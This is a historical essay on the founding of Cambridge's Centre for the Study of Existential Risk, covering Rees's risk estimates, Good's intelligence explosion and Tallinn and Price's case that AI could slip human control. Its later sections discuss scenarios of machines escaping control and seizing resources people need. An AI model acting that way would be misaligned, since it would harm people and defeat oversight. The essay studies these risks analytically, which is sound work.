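# Cambridge and existential risk, 2003 to 2012: from Martin Rees's Our Final Century to the announcement of CSER

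## The people, the ideas and the order of events

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Its staff study threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, including engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Its founders are the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to build Skype. The university announced their plan in November 2012, nine years after Rees published *Our Final Century*, a book on the subject.

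### What counts as an existential risk

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (whether the victims can recover). The theft of a car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal for the people who suffer it, and a thinner ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. If it came about, it "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

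Bostrom treated probability separately, by which he meant the best estimate people can make at the time. The first atomic test therefore counted as an existential risk, because some of the bomb's builders had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It counted even though physicists now know that this could not have happened.

Extinction, for example from an asteroid big enough to kill everybody, is one way to meet Bostrom's definition, but the second half also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation. He considered a nuclear war that left survivors in stone-age conditions, without functioning states or industry. However terrible, such a war would be an existential disaster in his sense only if the survivors' descendants could never rebuild. He excluded a smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, because humanity's long-run potential would survive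 it. The distinction between extinction and collapse matters for reading Rees, whose even odds in *Our Final Century* concern the survival of the present civilisation, not of the species.

Price later used the term more narrowly. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the *New York Times*, Price (2013) described existential risks as, roughly, catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault", because they arise from human technologies. This excludes asteroid impacts, which Bostrom's definition covers. Price knew that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could wipe people out, but he set such events aside because researchers had already studied them comparatively well and because he thought them arguably minor next to the technological risks. His definition was therefore partly a decision about what a new centre should work on. It was looser than Bostrom's in one respect,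 since Price did not specify how bad or how lasting a catastrophe had to be.

The narrower usage did not last. In a later interview with the journalist Richard Sergay, the centre's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, defined the term much as Bostrom had and gave an asteroid impact as his first example.

Bostrom's paper also contains an early ranking of the ways intelligent life might end suddenly, roughly in order of how probable he thought them. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second, and a badly programmed superintelligence was just above a genetically engineered virus. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Still, anyone who took it seriously would worry about AI at least as much as about biology, whereas biotechnology, as Price noted, gets most of the attention in Rees's work. The founders of CSER therefore inherited a shared term without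 an agreed list of priorities.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The worry about AI goes back to I. J. (Jack) Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician who broke codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and was a friend of Alan Turing. The classic statement is by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work.
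2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. The better machines design better ones still, and human intelligence falls far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition later troubled Tallinn and Price, but Good himself was hopeful. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." One estimate had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at £100 billion, and Good suggested valuing such a machine at a million times that, or a "megakeynes". He added that this value could be positive or negative, and that the human race might become redundant.

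Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his three steps don't establish that. The first step is a supposition, and Good gave little support for it. He thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. The third step assumes that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find. If better designs become harder to find at each round, the process could be slow or could stop.

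He had given a reason to expect speed a few years earlier, in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the printed version, contains a darker form of the same idea. Good guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near some critical size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. The outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and he thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings. He estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if people managed it within a century at all. This gave a range of about 1972 to 1989. The forecast was far too early, but the argument does not depend on a date.

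Good's 1965 paper appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, not in *New Scientist*, as the university said in its 2012 release on CSER. Virginia Tech, where Good later taught, keeps a copy marked as a reprint from that volume, copyright 1965, which is also the usual citation. The release also said that Good wrote the paper in 1965, but he developed it from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. The mistake about *New Scientist* probably came from confusing the paper with "Logic of Man and Machine", which Good also published in that magazine in 1965, according to Toon (2016) in *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*, a post on a chip company's blog.

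### The founders before they met

Rees had worried about catastrophe the longest. CSER (2021), the centre's account of its tenth anniversary, describes him as a lifelong "concerned scientist". As a student he was active in Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and in the 1980s he took part in the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss arms control and the dangers of war.

Rees was an astronomer who became Plumian Professor at Cambridge in 1973 and directed the university's Institute of Astronomy for ten years. Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, gives the dates of his later public offices: Master of Trinity, one of Cambridge's richest colleges, from 2004 to 2012; member of the House of Lords from 2005; and president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, from 2005 to 2010. He was already an eminent astronomer when he set out the alarming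 thesis of *Our Final Century*, but he took up all of these offices after the book. By 2011 he had also been pressing the university to take up large questions of policy.

Price, by contrast, was a philosopher of physics and language at the University of Sydney, where he directed the Centre for Time, a research group on the philosophy of time and the foundations of physics that began in 2002. His best-known book in that field, *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point*, came out in 1996. His earlier books were not about AI or disasters. He had heard of the intelligence explosion, but said he had never met anyone who treated it as pressing.

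On 6 April 2011, *Price from Sydney to Cambridge*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, reported that Price had accepted the Bertrand Russell Professorship at Cambridge, starting that October. Russell spent his last years campaigning against nuclear war, and Price pointed out the parallel in his 2013 essay. According to *Professor Huw Price*, a profile by the Cambridge policy centre CSaP, Price kept his Sydney chair until September 2012, so he held both professorships for most of the period in which the three founders made their plans.

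Tallinn told his own story to Edge. He grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia, and in 1989 he and some classmates wrote a simple action game and sold it to Sweden for about $5,000, a fortune in a country where the rouble was collapsing. He studied physics, made computer games for a decade, and then worked with the entrepreneurs Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis on Kazaa, a file-sharing program that brought them legal trouble. Skype followed, starting in late 2002 as a plan for sharing Wi-Fi connections. The engineers turned to internet calls after finding that existing calling software did not work properly behind firewalls. Tallinn sold his shares when eBay bought the company in September 2005 but kept working there.

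In 2009 Skype's founders and the private equity investors who had bought into the company fought a lawsuit over a technology licence. Tallinn was on the opposite side from Skype and could not do his normal job. He looked for other important things to work on and came across the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher in California, who argued that powerful AI would not turn out well unless people worked to make it do so. Tallinn met him that year. Tallinn first made donations and then began introducing the people and organisations in the field to one another. When he returned to Skype after half a year, the company had moved on without him, and he gradually withdrew.

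Tallinn stayed with the subject both because he was convinced of its importance and because he thought people should act where their extra effort makes the most difference. He judged that he could do little about inequality or global warming, which plenty of others were already working on, but that as a founding engineer of Skype he could bring money and credibility to a neglected cause.

### The field in 2011

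The cause was small, and Cambridge had no organisation working on it. Bostrom had moved to Oxford, where in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), partly to study existential risks, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. The other main organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, where Yudkowsky worked. It held a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

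The Singularity Institute's reputation and output were not yet secure when the charity evaluator GiveWell spoke to it in February 2011. GiveWell (2011), the notes of that conversation, describes some of the staff's work. Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as nutrition, and Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. These projects aimed to improve thinking in general and were at best indirectly connected with AI safety.

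In a conversation with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell on 10 May 2011, which the two edited for publication (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn said that he knew little of the institute's research output. He thought its great contribution was to have pointed out the problem, and it was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He knew of two to five research groups in the world, depending on how one counted, that took the safety of advanced AI seriously. Ten years later, he said that the study of existential risk in 2011 had lacked money, talented researchers and a reputation that would let academics risk a career on it.

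### Chronology

The founders first presented their plan for the centre as the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, and some accounts use that name. Mensing (2012) still used it on 5 December, in *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*. In November 2012 the university announced a proposal for the centre, and in January 2013 Price still wrote of working to establish it, although the university's case study *Existential Risk* later dated the founding to November 2012.

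- 2003: Rees publishes *Our Final Century*.
- 2004: Rees becomes Master of Trinity College, Cambridge.
- 2005: Bostrom founds the FHI at Oxford, and Rees becomes President of the Royal Society.
- September 2005: eBay buys Skype, and Tallinn sells his shares.
- 2006: The Singularity Institute holds its first Singularity Summit.
- 2009: Tallinn reads Yudkowsky during the Skype lawsuit, meets him and starts to fund work on existential risk.
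- April 2011: News breaks that Price has accepted the Bertrand Russell chair at Cambridge.
- Summer 2011: Price and Tallinn share a taxi in Copenhagen and talk about AI.
- October 2011: Price takes up the Cambridge chair.
- 2012: Rees, Price and Tallinn present the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk.
- November 2012: The university announces the proposed Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

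## Martin Rees's case: error, terror and even odds

### The argument of *Our Final Century*

During the Cold War, only the leaders of the nuclear powers could have brought civilisation down. Rees's starting point in *Our Final Century* is that new technology, especially biotechnology, will give comparable power to small groups and even individuals. Building a hydrogen bomb takes a large and conspicuous industrial effort, whereas someone can alter a virus in a small laboratory, using equipment with many innocent uses.

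Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an article for *Times Higher Education* that summarised the book, asked readers to imagine a doomsday machine with millions of independent fingers on the button. One person's irrational act, or one person's mistake, would be enough to set it off. The force of the example comes from the numbers. Suppose that everyone with the means to cause a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. With a thousand such people, the yearly chance of a disaster is about 0.1%. With a million, it is about 63%. (These figures are only an illustration, and Rees did not use them.)

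Rees doubted that the world would ever reach this extreme. He compared it to a very high house of cards, which would fall before anyone could finish it. He expected trouble much earlier, once millions of people could each cause as much harm as the worst terrorist attacks of the time. An attack would not need an organised network, "just a fanatic or weirdo" who thought like a designer of computer viruses. Society might gradually decay under the strain of knowing that nobody could prevent the next attack, so in Rees's account collapse does not depend on a single germ that kills most of humanity.

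Rees gives accidents as much weight as malice, hence his phrase "error or terror". Both concerns arose in 2011, when two research groups, one Dutch and one American, made the H5N1 influenza virus more virulent and more transmissible. Critics feared that such a virus might escape from a laboratory or that terrorists might release it.

Rees had limited faith in regulation. In *Science in a Complex World*, a lecture at London's Guildhall in June 2004, he said that rules on dangerous research could prove as hard to enforce internationally as the drug laws. Science is global, and much of it is under commercial pressure. He also rejected a proposal by Bill Joy, a computer scientist, to give up only the dangerous lines of research, because most discoveries have both good and bad uses and nobody can foresee them all. Rules that some people break can still reduce the number who have the means to do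 harm, though, and by Rees's own reasoning that would lower the risk.

Rees's case ends with what people stand to lose. The Sun will shine for about another six billion years, so most of the history of life may lie ahead. In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the American edition, Rees compared humans to the first aquatic creatures to crawl onto land. Their deaths would have jeopardized the evolution of land animals, and he thought whatever comes after humans might now depend on them in a similar way.

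### What the even odds cover

In his best-known sentence, Rees put the odds that "our present civilization on Earth" would last out the century at "no better than fifty-fifty." He explained in an interview about the book, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. In the 2004 lecture he said that an all-out nuclear war would have killed a billion people. He also told the interviewer that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die, and he repeated this fifteen years after the book in Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*.

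Many summaries nevertheless turned the estimate into one about extinction. Steve King, reviewing the book for *The Spectator*, wrote that humankind had no more than a 50-50 chance of lasting another hundred years (King's *Worst possible scenarios*, 2003). The publishers had encouraged this reading. Basic Books advertised the American edition with the claim that "our species" had no better than even odds, and the British edition had the subtitle *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*

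Rees's estimate can be converted into a yearly risk. If the risk is a constant *p* in each of the 97 years from 2003 to the end of 2100, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *p*)^97. Setting this equal to one half gives *p* ≈ 0.0071, or about 1 in 140 a year. Rees put the frequency of impacts by asteroids a few kilometres across at about one every ten million years, so the implied yearly risk of collapse is about 70,000 times as high.

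Rees did not assume a constant rate, and his argument implies that the risk rises as technology spreads. If so, it would have been below 0.7% a year at first and well above that later, so two or three decades without a collapse are only weak evidence against his estimate.

The even odds also apply to a disaster after which the survivors might rebuild, as in Bostrom's example of a nuclear war. Rees gave no comparable odds for extinction or a permanent collapse, the outcome that gives the book its cosmic stakes. In the University of Oxford's 2020 article *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that humanity does not get through the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. This is lower than Rees's figure, but the two don't conflict, since Ord was estimating the chance of something worse.

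The title added to the confusion. Rees had called the book *Our Final Century?*, but the British publisher removed the question mark and the American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*, because, Rees joked, Americans like instant gratification. *Times Higher Education* still printed the question mark on 18 April 2003, two weeks before publication, so its removal seems to have come late, or at least not everybody had heard about it. In a review on his own website, Campbell (2003) recalled a radio discussion in which Rees agreed that he should perhaps have added a question mark. This doesn't fit well with Rees's usual account that the publisher removed it, although Campbell may have misremembered the exchange.

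### Machines beside microbes

The book covers engineered pathogens, runaway nanomachines and superintelligent computers, but gives the computers much less weight than biology. In *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review for *The Independent*, Turney (2003) judged that "bio-error or bio-terror" alarmed Rees most, because engineered viruses were closer to reality than the other dangers. Campbell found a grim consolation in the book's near-term fears, because if they come true, technology will never reach the stage at which supercomputers could take over.

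In the 2004 lecture Rees attributed the idea of a machine takeover to "rather flaky futurologists", mostly in California. He described Good's argument without naming him and concluded that it was "probably science fiction", though he could not be absolutely sure. By 2014 he had become more interested. In another lecture that year, *The world in 2050 and beyond*, he credited Good by name and asked whether robots would stay docile or develop goals unrelated to human wishes. He had by then spent two years working with Price and Tallinn. His 2003 case for even odds, however, depended little on machines.

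### A small chance of killing everyone

One chapter of the book is titled "Extreme risks: a Pascalian wager", after Blaise Pascal's argument that a large enough prize justifies a bet at long odds. Rees applied the same reasoning to losses, and his main example was a particle accelerator.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashes the nuclei of heavy atoms together. Before it opened, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but they also looked for reassurance that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, so if the danger were real, stars should be blowing up more often than they do. One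 group used the observed rate of such explosions to calculate that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and described this as a safe and stringent bound.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, disagreed. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied the bound by the world's population:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

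Kent's figure of 120 deaths was an upper limit, not a prediction, and he stressed that the true risk might be zero, as it would be if current theory is right. He argued that a bound is reassuring by itself only if people would accept a risk that high. No government would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people, so this bound was not good enough without the theoretical arguments. A second group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. That group had earlier called an even weaker bound "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the claim after Kent criticised it.

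Kent then asked what a consistent standard would look like. British rules on nuclear waste capped the annual risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people at one in a million. The equivalent limit for an accident that kills everyone is about 1 in 10^15 per year. Kent also counted future people. If ten billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lives for a hundred years, that makes 10^17 lives, and including them tightens the limit to 1 in 10^22. He admitted that this step was controversial, partly because it is unclear who suffers the loss if future people never exist.

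The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the global population. Others objected that Kent had ignored the benefits of research. He replied that the public would not tolerate 120 certain deaths even with those benefits included. Some physicists proposed accepting an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid. Kent disagreed, and argued that nobody would let an industry that killed 10,000 extra people a year excuse itself by saying that everyone dies eventually.

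Rees had worked on a related problem in 1983, when he and the astrophysicist Piet Hut considered whether a collider could destabilise empty space and destroy all matter. They were also reassured by cosmic rays, which were much more likely than a collider to trigger such a disaster and had not done so. In the 2004 lecture Rees defined the seriousness of a threat as its probability multiplied by its consequences, and he said that even a small probability of catastrophe is unacceptable if the risk is global. He did not want scientists alone to decide which experiments go ahead.

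This reasoning does little to support the even odds. A risk of 2 in 100 million adds almost nothing to a 50% chance of collapse, which has to come from more likely dangers such as war and biology. There is also no natural test of those dangers comparable to the cosmic rays. For example, millions of people have never before had the tools to design a virus.

### What the reviewers made of it

In his *Literary Review* piece *Apocalypse Now*, the philosopher A. C. Grayling praised the book as lucid and calm and found "no element of scaremongering" in it. King thought it Rees's "gloomiest book by far" and recommended reading it with a stiff drink, but he did not dispute the argument.

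In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, Crispin Tickell (2003), a British former diplomat who wrote about the environment, doubted Rees's even odds because he had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense", at least once people recognise a problem. He also recalled how many earlier prophecies of doom had failed. Rees told *Vision* that people who found him too pessimistic were in denial about the growing power of individuals and small groups. That hardly answers Tickell, who had acknowledged this threat and called it very difficult to deal with. Neither man had a way to measure how well societies would adapt, so Turney's description of the odds as "pretty much guesswork" seems fair. Tickell also wanted more on new natural diseases such as AIDS and SARS, a criticism that looks stronger since Covid-19.

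In *End of the world?* (2003), the American physicist Robert Park objected to the Pascalian part of Rees's case. He discussed "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying machines consume the living world. Rees thought this very unlikely but did not dismiss it, while Park put the risk at zero. Park argued that bacteria are already tiny self-copying machines, and they have not consumed everything because they run out of food. He added that with enough effort people can imagine a disaster arising from almost any experiment, and that excessive caution has victims too. If HIV had appeared a decade earlier, scientists could not have identified an infection before the patient developed full-blown AIDS.

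Rees accepted much of this. In the 2004 lecture he said that a ban on all risky experiments would paralyse science, and he recalled that early steam boilers and surgery had killed many people. He wanted special caution only for experiments that might release a dangerous pathogen, create conditions without precedent in nature or have some other global downside. That leaves open how plausible an imagined disaster must be to justify such caution, which was Park's main complaint.

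### The bet with Steven Pinker

In 2002 Rees had offered a public bet on part of his argument through the website Long Bets. He predicted that a single event of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause one million casualties within a six-month period that began no later than 31 December 2020. He used "bioerror" to mean something with the same effect as a terrorist attack but without the intent. Casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, so the bet did not require a million deaths, although Turney and Campbell both said it did. Rees said he fervently hoped to lose.

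Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had written two books on the decline of violence and other ills, accepted Rees's bet in 2017, with a stake of $400 for charity. He argued that the odds are against any extreme event that has never happened before. The successful bioterrorist attacks he cited were small. A religious cult's food poisoning sickened 751 people and killed nobody, and the American anthrax letters killed five. Pinker also argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the skill and discipline to engineer a germ. He suspected that pessimism gets an unfair advantage because it sounds responsible. Rees replied that a good record is a poor guide to the risk, because a single disaster can wipe out many years of steady gains.

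Covid-19 far exceeded the threshold, but Rees had excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome of the bet depended on where the virus came from. The two men described what happened next in a joint article for the *New Statesman*, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021). When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But neither man could rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they immediately agreed to wait for better evidence. In June they warned that it might never come.

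The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both, later wrote in *Wuhan wager* that he expected Rees to pay at the end of that year, though he thought this would be the wrong result. It is unclear whether Rees has paid. Whether Covid came from a laboratory leak was still unresolved in 2026. Silver (2026), in *A New Piece of the Puzzle of Covid's Origin*, reported a series of failures in Wuhan's biohazard disposal system in the months before the outbreak, while Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, called a laboratory leak "plausible, though unproven". Proof of a leak would support Rees on error, but it would be weak evidence about terror or loners, since the suspected source is a large state institute.

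### Could one person do it?

The lone attacker, Rees's favourite example, is the weakest part of his case so far. Rees took part in a 2021 anniversary panel held by CSER, his own centre. The synthetic biologist Lalitha Sundaram said there that a single bioterrorist was very unlikely, at the moment, to kill large numbers of people, but that this might change over the next 10 to 20 years. The panellists noted that states, not terrorists, had run the largest biological weapons programmes, and that people had perhaps paid too much attention to bioterrorism.

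The best experimental evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI chatbots. Nobody taught them the procedures. AI made no significant difference to the main result, with 4 of the 77 people who had it completing the core tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 who did not (6.6%).

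The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

Most novices failed, which supports Pinker's view that skill is a barrier. But Rees's argument is about the rare person who succeeds, and nine of the 153 completed the core tasks within two months. They had advantages that a loner would lack, including a well-stocked laboratory, and the virus they produced was a standard research tool, not a weapon. The trial therefore suggests that the barrier is high for any one person, but it does not show that the barrier would hold if very large numbers of people tried.

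Experts may be the more immediate worry. Tabarrok cites a September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic on five cases in which researchers had turned to its models for work that might help someone develop a biological weapon. Some of the work had military links, and outsiders do not know what the researchers intended.

### What Rees asked of scientists and governments

Turney and Campbell both complained that Rees was better at listing dangers than at solving them. His main suggestions in the book were to narrow the gap between rich and poor, which might leave fewer people embittered, and to tolerate much more intrusive surveillance. In the following years he spoke increasingly about scientists' duties. In 2010 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks, and in 2011 he turned them into a book, *From Here to Infinity*. One of the talks, "Surviving the Century", returned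 to the theme of his 2003 book, and another, "The Scientific Citizen", was about scientists' place in public life.

He had already set out the main demands in the 2004 lecture. Scientists, he said, should give up experiments that are themselves dangerous or unethical, encourage good uses of their work and resist harmful ones as far as they can. He compared scientists to the parents of teenagers, who cannot control what their children do but ought to care. He wanted biologists and computer experts to follow the example of the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then campaigned for arms control, above all Joseph Rotblat.

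Rees wanted governments and other funders to change their priorities and spend more on renewable energy, environmental research and tropical infectious diseases. He thought the wider public should debate these choices. He repeatedly argued to Cambridge that universities could help, because they can bring experts together and make government policy more rigorous. He believed that academics had a special obligation to speak up, since they are freer than people who work for companies or the state. In 2004 he had said that independent entrepreneurs shared this freedom and obligation.

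## Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price's case: machines that outgrow human control

### The taxi in Copenhagen

Tallinn was the kind of independent entrepreneur Rees had urged to speak up in 2004, but he spoke about a danger that Rees had called "probably science fiction" that year. In August 2011 he raised it at a conference of physicists and philosophers.

The Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which supports research on basic questions in physics, held a conference on the nature of time from 27 August to 1 September that year. Price was on the organising committee, according to FQxI's *Setting Time Aright* (2011). The participants sailed from Bergen in Norway to Copenhagen, arriving on 29 August and staying three nights. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder wrote on her blog, in Backreaction's *FQXi Conference 2011* (2011), that about 130 scientists had been on the ship and that the attendees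 included a few people interested in AI, among them Tallinn.

Tallinn gave his talk on 30 August, the day before Hossenfelder reported it in Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). He said he had no doubt that people would soon create an AI superior to themselves. He feared it would wipe them out and wished more people would think about the risk.

Price says the taxi ride took place in Copenhagen that summer but gives no date. Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, adds that the two men were attending the same conference and that Price was on his way to its dinner. Neither names the conference. Linking the ride to the conference about time is an inference, but a strong one, since both men attended that conference and the city and season match. Price says the subject came up because he asked what Tallinn was working on, so he had probably not yet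 heard the talk.

Tallinn told Price that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price was struck to hear this from someone "with their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business", and impressed that Tallinn was spending much of his time trying to improve the odds. They met again privately soon afterwards.

In a 2018 interview with Nathan Labenz, *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, Tallinn described lending his reputation to the Singularity Institute's arguments as part of his method. He said he had first checked them for bugs, as he would check a program, and found them solid. He cited Price as someone who took the arguments seriously because Tallinn had endorsed them. A good programmer's confidence is some evidence that an argument is sound. But Tallinn's reputation gave people more reason to consider the arguments than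 to accept them, since he had earned it in file sharing and internet calls, not AI research.

### The intelligence stairway

Tallinn gave the argument a public hearing in Cambridge on 1 February 2012, in a fully booked lecture at Corpus Christi College. His abstract, in CSaP's *The intelligence stairway* (2012), relies on the notion of "optimisation power", which he treated as the ability to control the future. Every so often, a process on Earth produces something with more of this power than the process itself has, and the newcomer takes over. Tallinn called the pattern the intelligence stairway:

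1. About 4 billion years ago, physical systems appeared that could copy themselves, and evolution began.
2. Evolution produced humans, who can reshape the world far faster than evolution can. Technological progress has therefore largely replaced evolution as the main force shaping the future.
3. Technological progress may produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans do.
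4. AGI would take over technological progress from people, which would start Good's intelligence explosion.

Evolution creating humans is the only clear case so far of a process creating something that outdoes it. The stairway therefore illustrates Good's argument well but adds little independent evidence for it.

Tallinn then predicted an ecological catastrophe. He considered it almost inevitable once a machine could control its own destiny, according to *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012), a report for the centre that hosted the lecture. The technology writer John Naughton, who was in the audience, wrote in *Are we really “evolution’s biggest mistake”?* on his blog, Memex, that he could not follow the reasoning.

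Tallinn said in the 2018 interview that people can live only within a narrow range of conditions. A temperature change of a hundred degrees, tiny by astronomical standards, would kill everyone within minutes, and an AI would have no reason of its own to keep the planet comfortable. He also thought that calling AI an environmental risk would help countries discuss it, because everyone needs the same environment.

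Tallinn also said in the lecture that AGI would most likely arise by accident, from a bug in an AI program. Loveless reports an estimate from the lecture that about 300 people in the world might be able to create it. Naughton instead remembered 300 as the number of researchers working on AGI, and neither explains where the figure came from. The danger resembles the "error" half of Rees's "error or terror", since a few people's mistake could harm everybody. But 300 programmers are much easier to find and regulate than the millions of potential virus-makers in Rees's account.

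Tallinn did want regulation. He gave versions of the lecture in Vancouver later that month and in Sydney in July, and in both he compared two ways to avoid the catastrophe. One was what he called "Friendly AI" in *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences* (Tallinn, 2012). The notice of the Sydney lecture that Price circulated, *Jaan Tallinn (Skype co-founder) on Catastrophic Risk, Sydney Ideas, 17 July* (Price, 2012), described this as proving in advance that the intelligence explosion would go well for humanity. The other was to confine AI to narrow domains, so that it could never replace people as the drivers of technological progress. Tallinn thought this more practical. It would require a "practical safety protocol" for AI developers and someone to enforce it.

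### Price's three propositions

Price explained his own reasons in a *New York Times* essay in January 2013. His argument consists of three propositions and is more about the place of human intelligence in nature than about computers.

The first point is that human intelligence is a biological accident. Evolution had to produce a brain that could fit through the birth canal, run on about 1,000 calories a day and develop by small mutations from whatever existed before. An engineer without these constraints might do much better.

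The second is that this accident nevertheless makes people what they are and explains why they dominate other species. It has also hardly changed for thousands of years. Price compared it to a mountain on which humans have always lived, and from which they control the land around them.

The third is that technology will probably provide a way around the biological limits. People might alter their own minds or build machines that do what brains do, only faster and better.

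If all three are true, something that has stayed fixed throughout human history will start to change. Price could not say whether people would then live under superior machines, extend their own minds with them or turn into something no longer human. The propositions support this uncertainty, but they do not show that the outcome will be bad. Price accordingly concluded only that there were no compelling grounds for confidence that humanity would survive in reasonable shape. He was also vague about the date. In *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012), an Associated Press report from November, he predicted that intelligence would escape the constraints of biology "some time in this or the next century".

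He knew that the third proposition was the one people would dispute. Some critics say that nobody knows what intelligence is, so it makes no sense to ask whether machines will have more of it. Price answered that what matters is what intelligence does. Humans control their environment better than any other animal, and one can ask, without using the word "intelligence", whether machines might control it better still.

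Other critics say that computers will always lack something human, such as the ability to write philosophy. Price replied that a machine could be dangerous without it. He imagined an automated furniture factory that works out how to raise its output enormously by taking resources that people need to survive.

### Indifference, not hostility

In an August 2012 essay for The Conversation, *Artificial intelligence*, Price and Tallinn had explained in more detail why capable machines might do harm. They began with "narrow AI", meaning programs that do one kind of task. Computers had already overtaken people at chess and trivia games, and Price and Tallinn added driving, financial trading and speech recognition to the list. Most of these programs were useful, and none looked like the start of a disaster.

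However, one task in particular worried Price and Tallinn: programming. If computers wrote software better than people, Good's intelligence explosion could begin, and progress would then move at the speed of computers instead of human thought. Programming is itself a fairly narrow task, so Tallinn's safety protocol of confining AI to narrow domains would not be enough unless it also ruled out programming.

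Much of this has since happened. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents, which carry out programming tasks on their own, "basically didn't work" before December 2025 and basically have worked since (quoted in Willison 2026). Later in 2026, Simon Willison, a well-known programmer, wrote in his posts on AI-assisted programming that agents now produce most of the changes to his projects, though he still works with them until each feature is finished.

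Price and Tallinn thought machines were more likely to endanger people through indifference than through hatred. They argued that humans value love, happiness and even survival because of their evolutionary history, which computer programs do not share. Hostility comes from the same history, so they saw no reason to expect that from machines either. Gorillas, for example, are dying out mainly because humans control the environment in ways that happen to be bad for them, though few of those humans wish them any harm.

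The gorilla comparison shows how a species can lose out to a cleverer one without any malice, but it is misleading in one respect, since people are designing AI and gorillas had no part in designing humans. Price and Tallinn made much the same point at the end of the essay, where they took hope from developers still building AI piece by piece. They attributed most of the gloomy claims to unnamed "pessimists", without quite saying whether they were pessimists themselves.

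Price was less pessimistic than Tallinn. In January 2013 he wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn had been in the taxi, but added that Tallinn was not always that gloomy. In his later interview with Sergay, Price gave a rough guess of "naught to 10 percent" for the existential risk from AI, and the same for synthetic biology, but stressed that he was a philosopher and no expert. AI still worried him more, because he thought it could turn out wonderfully or terribly, with little in between. Tallinn told Edge that he had become much calmer, perhaps because he had got to know the people developing AI.

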